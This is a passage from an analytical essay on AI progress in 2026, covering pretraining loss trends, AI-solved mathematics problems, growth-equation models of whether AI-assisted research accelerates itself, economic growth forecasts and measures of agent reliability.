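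Anthropic published its own curve twelve days later, in Kaplan (2026), *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Jared Kaplan worked on the scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer. Anthropic's loss also appears to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat. The companies used different test texts, so their loss levels aren't directly comparable. This difference in shape is what gw's explanation would predict, since only OpenAI had the long delay. But if Anthropic's loss did start falling faster too, the delay can't be the full explanation.

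### Why other measures show no matching break

If OpenAI's base models suddenly improved several times faster, scores on tests of ability might also start rising faster. Neither Epoch AI's index nor METR's own capability index does so at the corresponding time. In a research note on 5 December, summarised by Techkoll, three METR researchers suggested a reason. Models differ both in how well they predict text and in how much they benefit from additional output tokens, such as those in a long chain of reasoning. Both indices don't limit how much a model writes, so either kind of progress can raise its score.

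OpenAI's record fits this explanation. GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but scored 127 and 149 on the edition of the index that Lorica (2026) cites in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. Much of that 22-point gain came from reinforcement learning, which pretraining loss does not measure. Kaplan reports the same pattern at Anthropic, where large-scale reinforcement learning greatly improved capability with almost no change in loss. In 2024 and 2025, OpenAI's models mostly improved by reasoning better, and in 2026 their pretraining improved quickly as well. If gains from reasoning slowed at about the time gains from pretraining sped up, the total could have risen in a fairly straight line.

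That would be a coincidence, and METR offers the idea only as a hypothesis. Alternatively, the indices themselves may tend towards straight lines. dprkay notes that people design new benchmarks in response to what models can do, and that developers train models with the benchmarks in mind. When a model already gets nearly everything right, its score also has little room to jump. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in METR's capability update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

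The loss data are therefore strong evidence that one input to capability changed sharply at one company, but much weaker evidence that what the finished models can do changed equally sharply. Progress sped up sevenfold if measured by the loss curve alone, but the Capabilities Index shows nothing unusual in 2026.

### Mathematics

Mathematics is the clearest case of a jump in results. Not long ago, people mocked the best models for failing to multiply numbers reliably. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high school students. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) recounts how AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, solved dozens of open problems in the few months before December 2026. djbinder thinks this has no precedent in the history of science, and that the closest comparison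 may be what professional Go players went through after the program AlphaGo.

OpenAI released the largest batch on 6 October. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that it contained 722 papers on 372 open problems, with about 63% of the problems fully solved and another 27% solved in special cases. The most striking result concerned the Riemann hypothesis, the claim that the important zeros of a certain function all lie on the middle line of a vertical strip. These zeros govern how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Mathematicians had previously ruled out zeros only in a thin, narrowing sliver at the edges of the strip. OpenAI's model ruled them out in an eighth of the strip on each side. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the full hypothesis with Claude.

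Neither skill at finding counterexamples nor much higher company spending on each problem explains the jump. Searching for counterexamples rewards speed more than insight, but only 78 of OpenAI's 372 results were counterexamples, and most were general proofs. Leech and colleagues report that a typical result took about three hours of the computing power behind an ordinary ChatGPT Pro subscription, which they very roughly estimate at $100 to $1,000, though the result on the Riemann hypothesis seems to have taken much more.

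Mathematicians had not expected this. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Tim Santens says he had considered OpenAI's partial result on the Riemann hypothesis "complete science fiction". Roman Sauer called two of the solutions deeply creative and recognised a favourite trick of his own in both, although the problems "could not be farther apart". Narayanan had doubted that language models could make such connections.

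But the surge in results could have come from steady improvement in the models. Famous open problems have accumulated for decades just beyond what the best mathematicians can solve. A system that improved at a steady rate would solve none of them for years, and then could solve many soon after it passed the best mathematicians. A proof also fails if any step is wrong, so a small drop in the error rate per step can greatly raise the share of long proofs that succeed.

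OpenAI's failures support the same conclusion. The company posed about 4,000 problems to its model, and the 372 it reported are roughly 9% of them. The formula behind Epoch AI's mathematics index shows what a steady rise looks like when problems differ in difficulty. Each model has an ability *θ*, each question has a difficulty *b*, and the chance of a correct answer depends on the gap between them, as 1/(1 + e^−(*θ*−*b*)) in the simplest version. When the gap is −4, the chance is about 2%. Raising the ability by two points at a time lifts the chance to 12%, then 50%, 88% and 98%. In this simple model, an AI that solves 9% of a set of problems is just entering the steep part of the curve. If so, the next models should solve many more of the remaining problems even without any unusual advance.

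The models probably did improve as well. The surge came a few months after OpenAI's loss began to fall quickly, and gw guesses that one of the company's celebrated proofs came from GPT-6.2 Astra or another model built on the same pretraining. But the surge seems to have been sudden mostly because the task has a threshold. The mathematical results also show that a threshold effect can matter as much as a leap in the technology, because a problem stays solved however it was solved.

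So far, this jump in capability has had little wider impact. Three days after OpenAI's release, Aaronson wrote in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that he knew of no direct practical use for any of the results, though he was sure that people who understood the new ideas would eventually find some.

Nothing similar has happened in work without a clear test of success. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at judging philosophical arguments. But METR now rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while a year earlier it rated the best models "clearly below the bar". A count of useful designs would have missed this improvement because it would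 have stayed at zero, as a count of famous theorems did until this year.

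## Does AI that does AI research speed itself up?

METR attributes most of Anthropic's recent speed-up to AI helping with the research. That help could start a runaway acceleration only if it outweighs diminishing returns. Economists have an equation for comparing these two effects, and many arguments about an intelligence explosion use some version of it.

### The growth equation

Let *S* be the level of AI software, meaning how much a developer can get out of a given set of chips, and let *R* be the research effort that goes into improving it. Then

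growth rate of *S* = *R*^λ × *S*^(−β)

The exponent λ describes how much extra effort helps. It is usually below 1, because researchers duplicate each other's work and some steps have to wait for others. The exponent β describes how quickly improvements get harder to find. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, doubling the research effort makes software improve about 1.5 times as fast (2^0.6), but each doubling of the software's level slows further improvement by about 29% (2^−0.5 is 0.71).

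While people do the research, *R* depends on hiring. If AI does it, *R* rises with *S*, because software that is twice as efficient lets a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. The growth rate then becomes *S*^(λ−β). Researchers usually compare the two exponents as a ratio, *r* = λ/β. The growth rate rises over time if *r* is above 1 and falls if it is below 1.

In the example, *r* is 1.2, and each doubling of *S* takes about 7% less time than the last. These times shrink fast enough to have a finite sum, so all the doublings together, including the first, would take about 15 times as long as the first. If λ were only 0.35, *r* would be 0.7, and each doubling would take about 11% longer than the last. If the first doubling takes six months, the results are:

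| *r* | Each doubling compared with the last | Ten doublings (about a thousandfold) | All further progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 7% shorter | 3.7 years | infinite after 7.5 years |
| 1.0 | the same | 5 years | steady growth |
| 0.7 | 11% longer | 8.3 years | ever slower growth |

Software cannot become infinitely good, so it would reach some limit before the 7.5 years were up. The table also shows that an *r* slightly above 1 does not produce an explosion within weeks. How fast growth accelerates depends on the gap between λ and β, and on how long the first doubling takes.

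The first doubling could take much less than six months, because AI could add far more researchers than the company ever employed. If *R* suddenly rose tenfold, software would at first improve about four times as fast with λ at 0.6, and 2.2 times as fast with λ at 0.35. With the lower value, *r* is below 1, which rules out runaway growth, so the surge would fade. But software would still become about 200 times better, over roughly two and a half years, before the pace fell back to its old level.

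### Estimates of *r*

If people do the research and their effort grows at a steady rate, the equation implies that software efficiency will eventually grow at *r* times that rate. Researchers can therefore estimate *r* from historical data by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. For example, if software efficiency doubled every twelve months and research effort doubled every ten months, *r* would be about 0.83.

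Ege Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI made such estimates in 2024. They got about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish and above 1 for some other kinds of software, but the uncertainty was large. In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) concluded from evidence of this kind that the feedback loop could overcome diminishing returns even without more chips.

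Davidson and Tom Houlden then estimated the size of the effect in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Forethought, 2025). They put *r* between 0.4 and 3.6, with a middle value of 1.2. Combining this with guesses about the initial surge and the limits of software, they estimated about a 60% chance that AI would compress more than three years of progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. Their range for *r* includes both accelerating and slowing progress, so the percentages depend heavily on judgment.

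The historical figures may also overstate *r*. Researchers had more computing power almost every year, so some of the progress attributed to their effort may have come from the extra experiments this power let them run.

### Whether scarce computing power would stop it

AI could multiply the number of researchers much faster than anyone could multiply the number of chips. How much the slower growth in chips limits progress depends on how easily research labour can replace computing power, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ. Small differences in σ can lead to very different conclusions about an intelligence explosion. Suppose labour and computing power matter equally at first, and the number of researchers then becomes unlimited while the number of chips stays the same. Research output could grow at most 2-fold if σ is 0.5, 16-fold if σ is 0.8 and 512-fold if σ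 is 0.9, but it would have no ceiling if σ is 1 or more.

In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate σ from the spending of four AI companies. Their first method gave about 2.6, which would make computing power no obstacle, but their second gave roughly zero, which would make it a decisive one. The second method assumes that useful experiments have to be nearly as large as the biggest training runs. Better software lets a company run more useful experiments on the same chips only if those experiments don't have to grow along with the largest models.

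Eth and Davidson consider two obstacles of this kind: training a system from scratch takes months, and many experiments need a lot of computing power. They think developers could get around both, since better algorithms have historically made experiments and training runs more efficient. A company that doubles its efficiency could finish the same training run in half the time. But it couldn't also use that gain to train a larger model, so developers would use some of each improvement to keep training time from slowing the feedback loop.

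The supply of computing power is growing. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates fourfold annual growth in Anthropic's spending on it, from $433 million in 2023 to an annual rate of nearly $40 billion in the third quarter of 2026. It also estimates that capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The Decoder reports that computing power is the only limit on the pace in Anthropic's scenario for full recursive self-improvement. Scarce chips are therefore a good reason to doubt an intelligence explosion within weeks, but a weaker reason to doubt an acceleration over several years.

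### What the companies reported in 2026

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Both estimates are based on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

This is a very fast rise, but it is weak evidence of how much research has sped up. If Claude had taken over 26% of the work people used to do and finished it instantly, while everything else took as long as before, research would go about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). A reader of Redwood Research's blog adds that measures like this are also flawed because having AI changes what work a company does. If Claude runs a thousand small experiments that nobody would otherwise have run, its share of the work goes up without freeing anyone's time.

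Anthropic has also estimated the speed-up directly. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that the company told the public in August that AI was making its research significantly faster but had not yet doubled the pace. The private version was less certain, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). Its central estimate was just under a twofold speed-up. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but called a figure above two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. In the *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR's reviewers agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

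METR's larger study involved eleven weeks at Anthropic, about fifteen interviews and a great deal of internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gives 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'.

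METR's staff guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If Anthropic's pace has doubled and AI supplied 80% of the increase, its pace without AI would be 1.2 times the old one, so AI makes its progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

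Outsiders can't check much of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR also says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The study is still the best evidence that AI is speeding up AI research, because METR took no payment for it and saw data that no other outsider has seen.

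Even if the estimate is exactly right, it doesn't show that *r* is above 1, because Anthropic has gone from little help from AI to a lot, which would raise the pace whatever *r* is. The acceleration would continue if *r* is high, but if *r* is low it would fade once AI had taken over most of the work it could do. The two cases could look the same while AI's share of the research is still rising.

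In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, and the company's internal capability index kept rising at a steady rate. The company credited its Gemini 4 Argon model's above-trend score to more computing power and organisational investment. But in late November, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

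Kavukcuoglu used "recursive self-improvement" to mean AI helping to build its successors, which is a much weaker claim than a loop that runs without people. Both accounts could also be true under the growth equation, because improvements keep getting harder to find and a company needs more and more research effort just to stay on its old trend. AI could be supplying much of that effort without pushing progress above the trend. The October account is better evidence of whether progress has sped up, since it compares measured progress with a trend, though it may have been out of date by the time of the interview.

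### How much more productive researchers are

Anthropic's researchers said in February that Claude Opus 4.6 made them about twice as productive. For Claude Mythos Preview, the next model, the average estimate was four times. Todd reports these figures in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, an analysis from spring 2026, but doubts them partly because the survey was informal and gave too much weight to the heaviest users.

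People are also poor at judging how much AI helps them. In a 2025 trial, METR randomly decided whether experienced open-source programmers could use AI on each task. The programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that newer models do speed programmers up, but that this kind of trial no longer works well. Some programmers refused to take part or held back the tasks on which they expected AI to help most, so the results probably understate the gain. Many now run several agents at once, which makes it hard to tell how long any one task took.

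METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic's use of such surveys in a review of the company's February risk report. The reviewers thought the survey provided little evidence about overall risk because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions.

Even an accurate productivity figure would not show how much faster AI improves when researchers get more done. Redwood Research guesses in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that researchers would have to work about five times as fast to double the overall pace of AI progress. Anthropic thought they would have to work about 40 times as fast, roughly ten times the gain it had observed. If the relationship is a simple power law, a true fourfold gain would make progress about 1.8 times as fast on Redwood Research's guess and 1.3 times as fast on Anthropic's. Todd prefers an estimate from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood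 Research that the true gain was about 1.6 times, not four, which he thinks would have made AI progress about 1.2 times as fast.

### Why more code need not mean much faster progress

Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, estimated the effect on research. He assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI had not helped with anything else. In the simplest economic model, their total output then rises to about 2.8 times its earlier level (the square root of eight).

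Kwa's estimate hardly depends on how well code substitutes for other research work (σ), staying between 2.75 and 2.91 for any σ from 0.5 to 2. When code is a poor substitute, researchers soon have more of it than they can use, so they spend less time coding. To produce eight times as much code in less time, AI must have sped up coding by about 23 times when σ is 0.5, which frees a lot of time for other work. When code is a good substitute, researchers spend nearly all their time coding, so a much smaller speed-up explains the same increase.

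He then allows for computing power by using Greenblatt's rule that research speed scales with labour to the power of 0.55. Under this rule, researchers who get 2.8 times as much done would make research about 1.8 times as fast. That is close to the 1.7 calculated from METR's later figures, although the two calculations use quite different evidence.

Kwa lists several reasons why the true figure could be lower. AI may use more lines to do the same thing. In METR's 2025 trial, ten programmers who worked both with and without AI wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines with it. Adjusting for the middle of that range reduces an eightfold increase in code to about 4.4-fold. Under Kwa's more cautious model, researchers' output would then roughly double. Researchers may also use AI to produce code they would not have thought worth writing by hand. For example, METR staff have used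 it to build a tool that draws a project's tasks as a diagram, and to redo all of a project's statistics for a single check. People may also spend more time coding because it has become more fun.

Redwood Research argues that even if AI writes 90% of the code, engineers may be less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce code of very little value.

More recent figures suggest that counting lines of code is becoming less useful. Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026), citing a securities filing, reports that each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024. If Kwa's simplest method still worked, researchers would be getting nearly seven times as much done, and research would be almost three times as fast. METR wouldn't rule that out, but its central estimate is much lower. More likely, a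 growing share of the code adds little to the research.

Coding is also only part of a programmer's job. Narayanan divides software work into deciding what to build, building it, and delivering something the firm can answer for. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, he says AI speeds up only the building, which was about a third of the work to begin with. If building took no time and the rest took as long as before, the whole job would go 1.5 times as fast.

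Kwa's calculation shows that the limit can't be quite this strict at Anthropic. If coding took half of researchers' time and the other half rigidly limited what they could do, they could use at most twice as much code, but they produced eight times as much. Either some of the extra code replaces other kinds of research work, or researchers are producing a lot of code they don't need.

The work people still do is also changing. Clark says some of his colleagues at Anthropic had stopped writing code by February 2026 and mostly managed Claude and checked its output. He describes people moving into a "verification layer" on top of a growing organisation of AI agents, and says people are often what slows the agents down. In one experiment, a single person set the initial directions for nine research agents. A team that already has more code than it can check would gain little from faster coding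 but could gain a lot from faster checking, though only if it can trust whatever does the checking.

### A test on a real research problem

METR has tried to compare AI and human research by working out what each achieves for the same money. Its measure, which it calls the expenditure horizon, is the budget above which people make more progress per dollar than an AI agent.

The test used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. It is a useful stand-in for real AI research because the models are cheap to train and people have already worked hard on the problem. Muon, a now widely used optimiser (a method for adjusting a model's internal numbers during training), started there. Two experienced contributors told METR that making training 1% faster takes about 16 hours of labour, or $2,400 at $150 an hour.

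METR started its agents from a record set in March 2026, a training time of about 86 seconds. It then ran six long attempts, spending more than $10,000. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but their gains were random variation and disappeared when METR retested them. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements. The horizons ranged from zero to $3,000. At the price METR calculated for human labour, $3,000 buys a speed-up of little more than 1%.

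METR compares this to picking apples. An agent that can reach only the low branches picks those apples easily and then gets stuck, and a second agent of the same height doesn't help. In the growth equation, this would mean that useful research effort grows much more slowly than the number of copies of the same AI. A more capable model could still reach higher branches. If agents' returns stopped falling faster than people's, the horizon would no longer exist. If that happened across frontier AI research, many definitions would count the research as automated.

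The test has important limits. The models are now out of date, and the agents worked without people, though a person and an agent together might do much better than either alone. METR's set-up was also probably inefficient, with experiments making up 70–90% of the cost of most attempts. METR thinks a cheaper set-up would not have changed the horizons dramatically, but the high share spent on experiments shows how computing power can limit AI research even on a very small model.

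### Whether AI improves only at work that someone can check

Narayanan thinks AI does best at work that someone can verify, so he expects recursive self-improvement to make models faster and more efficient but not more creative.

Much of the evidence for a speed-up comes from work whose results can be checked. METR's estimate for Anthropic covers only well-specified tasks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites CORE-Bench, a test of whether AI can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had almost no room left to improve fifteen months later. But reproducing a result is a task with a known answer. In November 2026, Epoch AI tried six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee.

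There is also some evidence that AI's research judgment is improving. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an Anthropic experiment in which Claude had to choose the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude matched the human researcher's judgment 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. This is a large gain in five months on a task that is fairly hard to check. But choosing one step is easier than choosing a project, where a bad decision may not become obvious for months.

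The NanoGPT results complicate Narayanan's objection. Few research problems are easier to check than one scored by training time, yet the agents made only modest gains. A clear score helps AI learn and search, but it doesn't guarantee that AI will find improvements that people have missed.

The main question for the feedback loop is whether gains on checkable measures spread to other abilities. AI research has many such measures, including the pretraining loss that fell quickly at OpenAI in 2026. If a lower loss makes models better at nearly everything, as OpenAI's chief scientist believes, AI could improve its own judgment by working on a number it can check. But judgment may depend on something the loss doesn't capture, in which case models could become much cheaper and faster while people still had to choose what to work on.

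Narayanan is testing part of this. His team gives agents a few thousand dollars and a somewhat open-ended research problem whose solution people have found but not yet published. The people who spent months on the problem then judge the agents' work. This should show whether agents can exercise judgment when they have no score to aim for and can't look up the answer.

### What would settle the matter

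METR says it would learn a lot from an experiment comparing people with and without AI, but that this is hard to organise. An AI company is in the best position to run one. It could assign research teams at random to use either its newest model or one from a year earlier, give every team the same computing power, and let them work for several months. Outsiders would choose the measures of progress in advance, and experts would judge some open-ended work without knowing which team produced it. Giving the comparison teams an older model, instead of none, might avoid the refusals that spoiled METR's follow-up trial.

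This measurement would show how much AI speeds up research, but not the value of *r*. To estimate *r*, the company would have to repeat the measurement over several generations of models and check whether each equal proportional improvement took less time than the last, after allowing for growth in computing power. AI would also have to be doing nearly all the research, because otherwise its rising share of the work could make progress accelerate even if *r* were low.

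Anthropic has proposed that companies publish how they divide their computing power, what share of the research AI does, and how well people oversee the agents. If every large developer published these figures, outsiders could at least separate the effect of AI researchers from the effect of more chips. Chip rental prices may offer another clue. Todd reasons that if AI workers became as useful as people, companies would bid up the rent for the chips those workers run on, from about $2 an hour towards a white-collar wage of around $50. Rental prices usually fall by about 30% a year, but they rose by 30% in the four months before he wrote. The growing popularity of coding agents could also explain that rise, even if AI research had not sped up.

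Measuring *r* would take time even with good data. With the values of β and λ used earlier, the doubling time after five doublings would be 29% shorter if *r* was 1.2 and 68% longer if it was 0.7, a difference that should be visible despite a lot of noise. If *r* was 1.05, the doubling time would be only about 8% shorter, which would be easy to miss. If the first doubling took six months, five would take about two years even with *r* at 1.2, and by then the software would be 32 times better.

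## How fast does capability change the economy?

A company with unlimited AI programmers may still have to wait for the people who check their code. The wider economy has similar bottlenecks, because making most products involves many different tasks. For example, a builder who gets architectural plans for free still has to wire the house and put on a roof.

Suppose a report takes someone ten hours to write, and AI makes five hours of that work instant and free. The same person can then write two reports in the time one used to take. If AI takes over nine of the ten hours, the person can write ten. In general, if work needs its tasks in fixed proportions and AI makes a share *s* of them instant and free, output per worker rises by a factor of at most 1/(1−*s*):

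| Share of work AI does | Output per worker, at most | Yearly growth if this takes 20 years | If it takes 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 3.5% | 7% |
| 75% | 4 times | 7% | 15% |
| 90% | 10 times | 12% | 26% |
| 99% | 100 times | 26% | 58% |
| 100% | no limit | | |

Partial automation is less dramatic than it sounds. If AI could do half of everyone's work but took 20 years to spread, it would add at most 3.5 percentage points to annual growth.

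Automating the last tasks raises output far more than automating the first. Raising the share of tasks automated from 40% to 50% increases output by a fifth, going from 80% to 90% doubles it, and going from 90% to 99% multiplies it by ten. A model almost as capable as AGI could therefore have a much smaller economic effect. While people have to do any essential task, the number of people limits output. Once AI can do all of them, the limit becomes the number of chips, robots and power stations, and an economy can use its output to build more of those. This is probably the best economic reason to think that AGI would differ in kind from earlier models.

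Real gains would often be smaller than those in the table, because AI isn't free and workers may not be able to move to the tasks that remain. Free translation doesn't ease a shortage of electricians if translators can't wire houses. But fixed proportions are a strict assumption, and output can rise above the limit where people can use more of what AI makes cheap in place of other things. For example, a patient who gets good advice from an AI may need fewer visits to a doctor.

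### Why growth forecasts differ so much

Forecasts of AI's effect on economic growth range from less than 0.1 percentage points a year to more than 30% a year. The lowest well-known figure comes from Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), which multiplies the share of tasks that AI would profitably take over within ten years (about 4.6%) by the average cost saving on those tasks (about 14%). The result is a productivity gain of about 0.66% over the decade, or less than 0.1 percentage points a year. According to *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026), Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's data and estimated 0.7 points a year. Both estimates cover only the next decade, and Acemoglu's leaves out any large effect of AI on invention.

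In an earlier model by Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, automation can go much further and AI can take over research as well as production. Growth can become explosive if AI fully automates both. But it can also stay modest even when automation is nearly complete, because spending shifts towards whatever improves slowest, an effect economists call Baumol's cost disease. For example, a string quartet needs as many players as it did in 1800, so concerts have become expensive compared with manufactured goods.

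Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti have estimated how much the slow tasks, which they call "weak links", would limit the gains from AI. They assume that one task can't easily replace another (an elasticity of substitution, σ, of 0.3). If AI became infinitely productive at software, which makes up about 2% of US GDP, GDP would rise by 2% at most. If it became infinitely productive at all the work that people can do on a computer, which they estimate is a third of GDP, GDP would rise by about 18%. These figures assume that nobody changes jobs. If the people and machines that AI replaced could do the remaining work equally well, the 18% gain would be nearly 80%.

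Jones often points out that a desktop computer now has about 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) suggests that few people who knew this in 1970 would have predicted that the US economy would simply keep growing at 2% a year.

Jones and Tonetti also simulate the future with a model in which automation and research speed each other up. If machines keep improving at the pace typical of American business since 1950, growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. If all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry have, growth approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Infinite income is impossible, so the model no longer describes a real economy by then.

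The historical half of their work is more optimistic about automation than the phrase "weak links" suggests. They calculate that if machines had taken over no new tasks after 1950, American business would have lost 87% of its productivity growth up to 2023. But they had no direct record of when machines took over each task, so they asked ChatGPT to estimate it, which they call a "heroic measurement". In their main estimate, machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs. If automation happened at half the pace ChatGPT estimated, that minimum falls to 0.1 percentage points.

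At the other extreme, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, see about an even chance that, by the end of the century, automation will become widespread and growth will then exceed 30% a year. They argue that if AI can replace workers, an economy can build workers just as it builds machines. Doubling both workers and machines would double output and research. They estimate that the extra research would eventually raise productivity by about 25%, even though ideas get harder to find. Output would then be 2.5 times as high, and reinvesting it would make the next round of growth larger than the last.

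Their second argument needs no new inventions. They used estimates of the brain's computing power to calculate that hardware able to do one person's work would cost about $15,000. If so, an economy that invested a fifth of its output could grow by over 30% a year just by building more of this hardware. If the brain's computing power were ten times higher, which they don't rule out, such growth would have been unlikely at 2023 prices. They take regulation and shortages of land and energy seriously, but complain that critics rarely calculate how much these would slow growth.

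*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) considers the long run after AGI arrives. Restrepo, an economist on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, distinguishes bottleneck work, without which growth stops, from supplementary work, which people value but which isn't needed for growth. Producing energy and food is probably bottleneck work, while arts and crafts may be supplementary. He shows that AI eventually does at least part of every kind of bottleneck work. From then on, human work and computing power add to each other instead of multiplying, and output grows as fast as computing power.

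People in this model could still earn more on average than before AGI. But nobody would pay them more than it costs to do the same work with computers, so their share of total income would shrink towards zero. If one unit of computing power could do everything people can do, labour would get at most half of all income when the economy had one unit, 10% when it had nine, and 1% when it had 99.

These forecasts differ mostly because they make different assumptions about how much work AI takes over, and how soon. Acemoglu assumed less than 5% within ten years. Erdil and Besiroglu considered AI doing nearly all work, including research. In a formula that assumes tasks are combined in fixed proportions, automating 5% of the work raises output by about 5%, while automating 99% raises it a hundredfold.

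Estimates also depend heavily on assumptions about bottlenecks. In an example from Erdil and Besiroglu, AI automates 90% of tasks and output rises 100-fold, assuming that the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 0.5 and that all workers can move to the remaining tasks. If σ is 0.3, as Jones and Tonetti assume, output rises about 27-fold. If workers also can't switch tasks, it rises only 2.7-fold. These assumptions stop mattering once AI can do every essential task. The main question is therefore whether some essential tasks will stay out of AI's reach, which can't be determined from economic data collected when people did those tasks.

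In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), Coey also traces the disagreement largely to the assumption of weak links. The blogger at Bayesian Investor found much of a talk by Jones sensible, but in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, believing that automation will happen earlier than Jones is willing to imagine. Some economists also disagree with Jones. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a recent model in which growth can become explosive despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

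Every one of these models simplifies the bottlenecks. For instance, *GATE* (2025), which presents a model from Epoch AI, uses a single fixed number for how well AI work and human work replace each other. It also leaves out laws that might reserve some jobs, such as a judge's, for people. Such laws could keep growth down even if AI could do everything.

### Ability and reliable use

When AI does a task well but not reliably, someone has to check the result, and checking becomes one of the tasks that limit output. How much a firm has to check depends on whether it knows which tasks the AI will get wrong.

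An agent with 70% accuracy might do seven tasks out of ten correctly every time and always fail at the other three. A firm could give it the seven and keep the three for people. Or the agent might fail at any task 30% of the time, so someone would have to check everything. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan reports that none of the agent benchmarks his team examined distinguished between these two cases.

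His group at Princeton has tried to measure the difference. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) run an agent on each task several times to find its success rate *p*, then average (2*p* − 1)² over the tasks to get a consistency score. The first agent in the example scores 1, because each *p* is either 0 or 1. The second scores (2 × 0.7 − 1)², or 0.16. They also measure eleven other things, including whether an agent still works when someone rephrases the instructions, whether it can detect when it has probably failed, and how much damage its failures do.

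Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released over about two years. Accuracy rose sharply, but according to Narayanan, reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. This helps explain why many companies that rushed to automate whole processes have had trouble, such as agents deleting important data.

The finding has two weaknesses. The study came out in February 2026, so it doesn't cover that autumn's much stronger models. Part of the reliability score depends on whether an agent takes similar steps at a similar cost each time, so an agent that got everything right by different routes would lose marks, even though many users wouldn't mind the variation. Rabanser and colleagues accept that repeating the same steps may be undesirable in creative work.

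*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a newer test from Google, does cover recent models. It has 136 easy questions, each with three close variants. In one, the model has to count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. The five best models got 96% to 98% of answers right on a single try. When success meant getting a question and all its variants right four times each, which takes 16 correct answers in a row, the average fell to 86%. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and letting models reason for longer helped much less with it than with text.

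The lower figure is more encouraging than it looks because the errors cluster on particular questions. If errors were random, a model with a 97% chance of success on each try would get all 16 right only 61% of the time, much less often than it actually does. A firm can find out which tasks cause the errors and give those to people.

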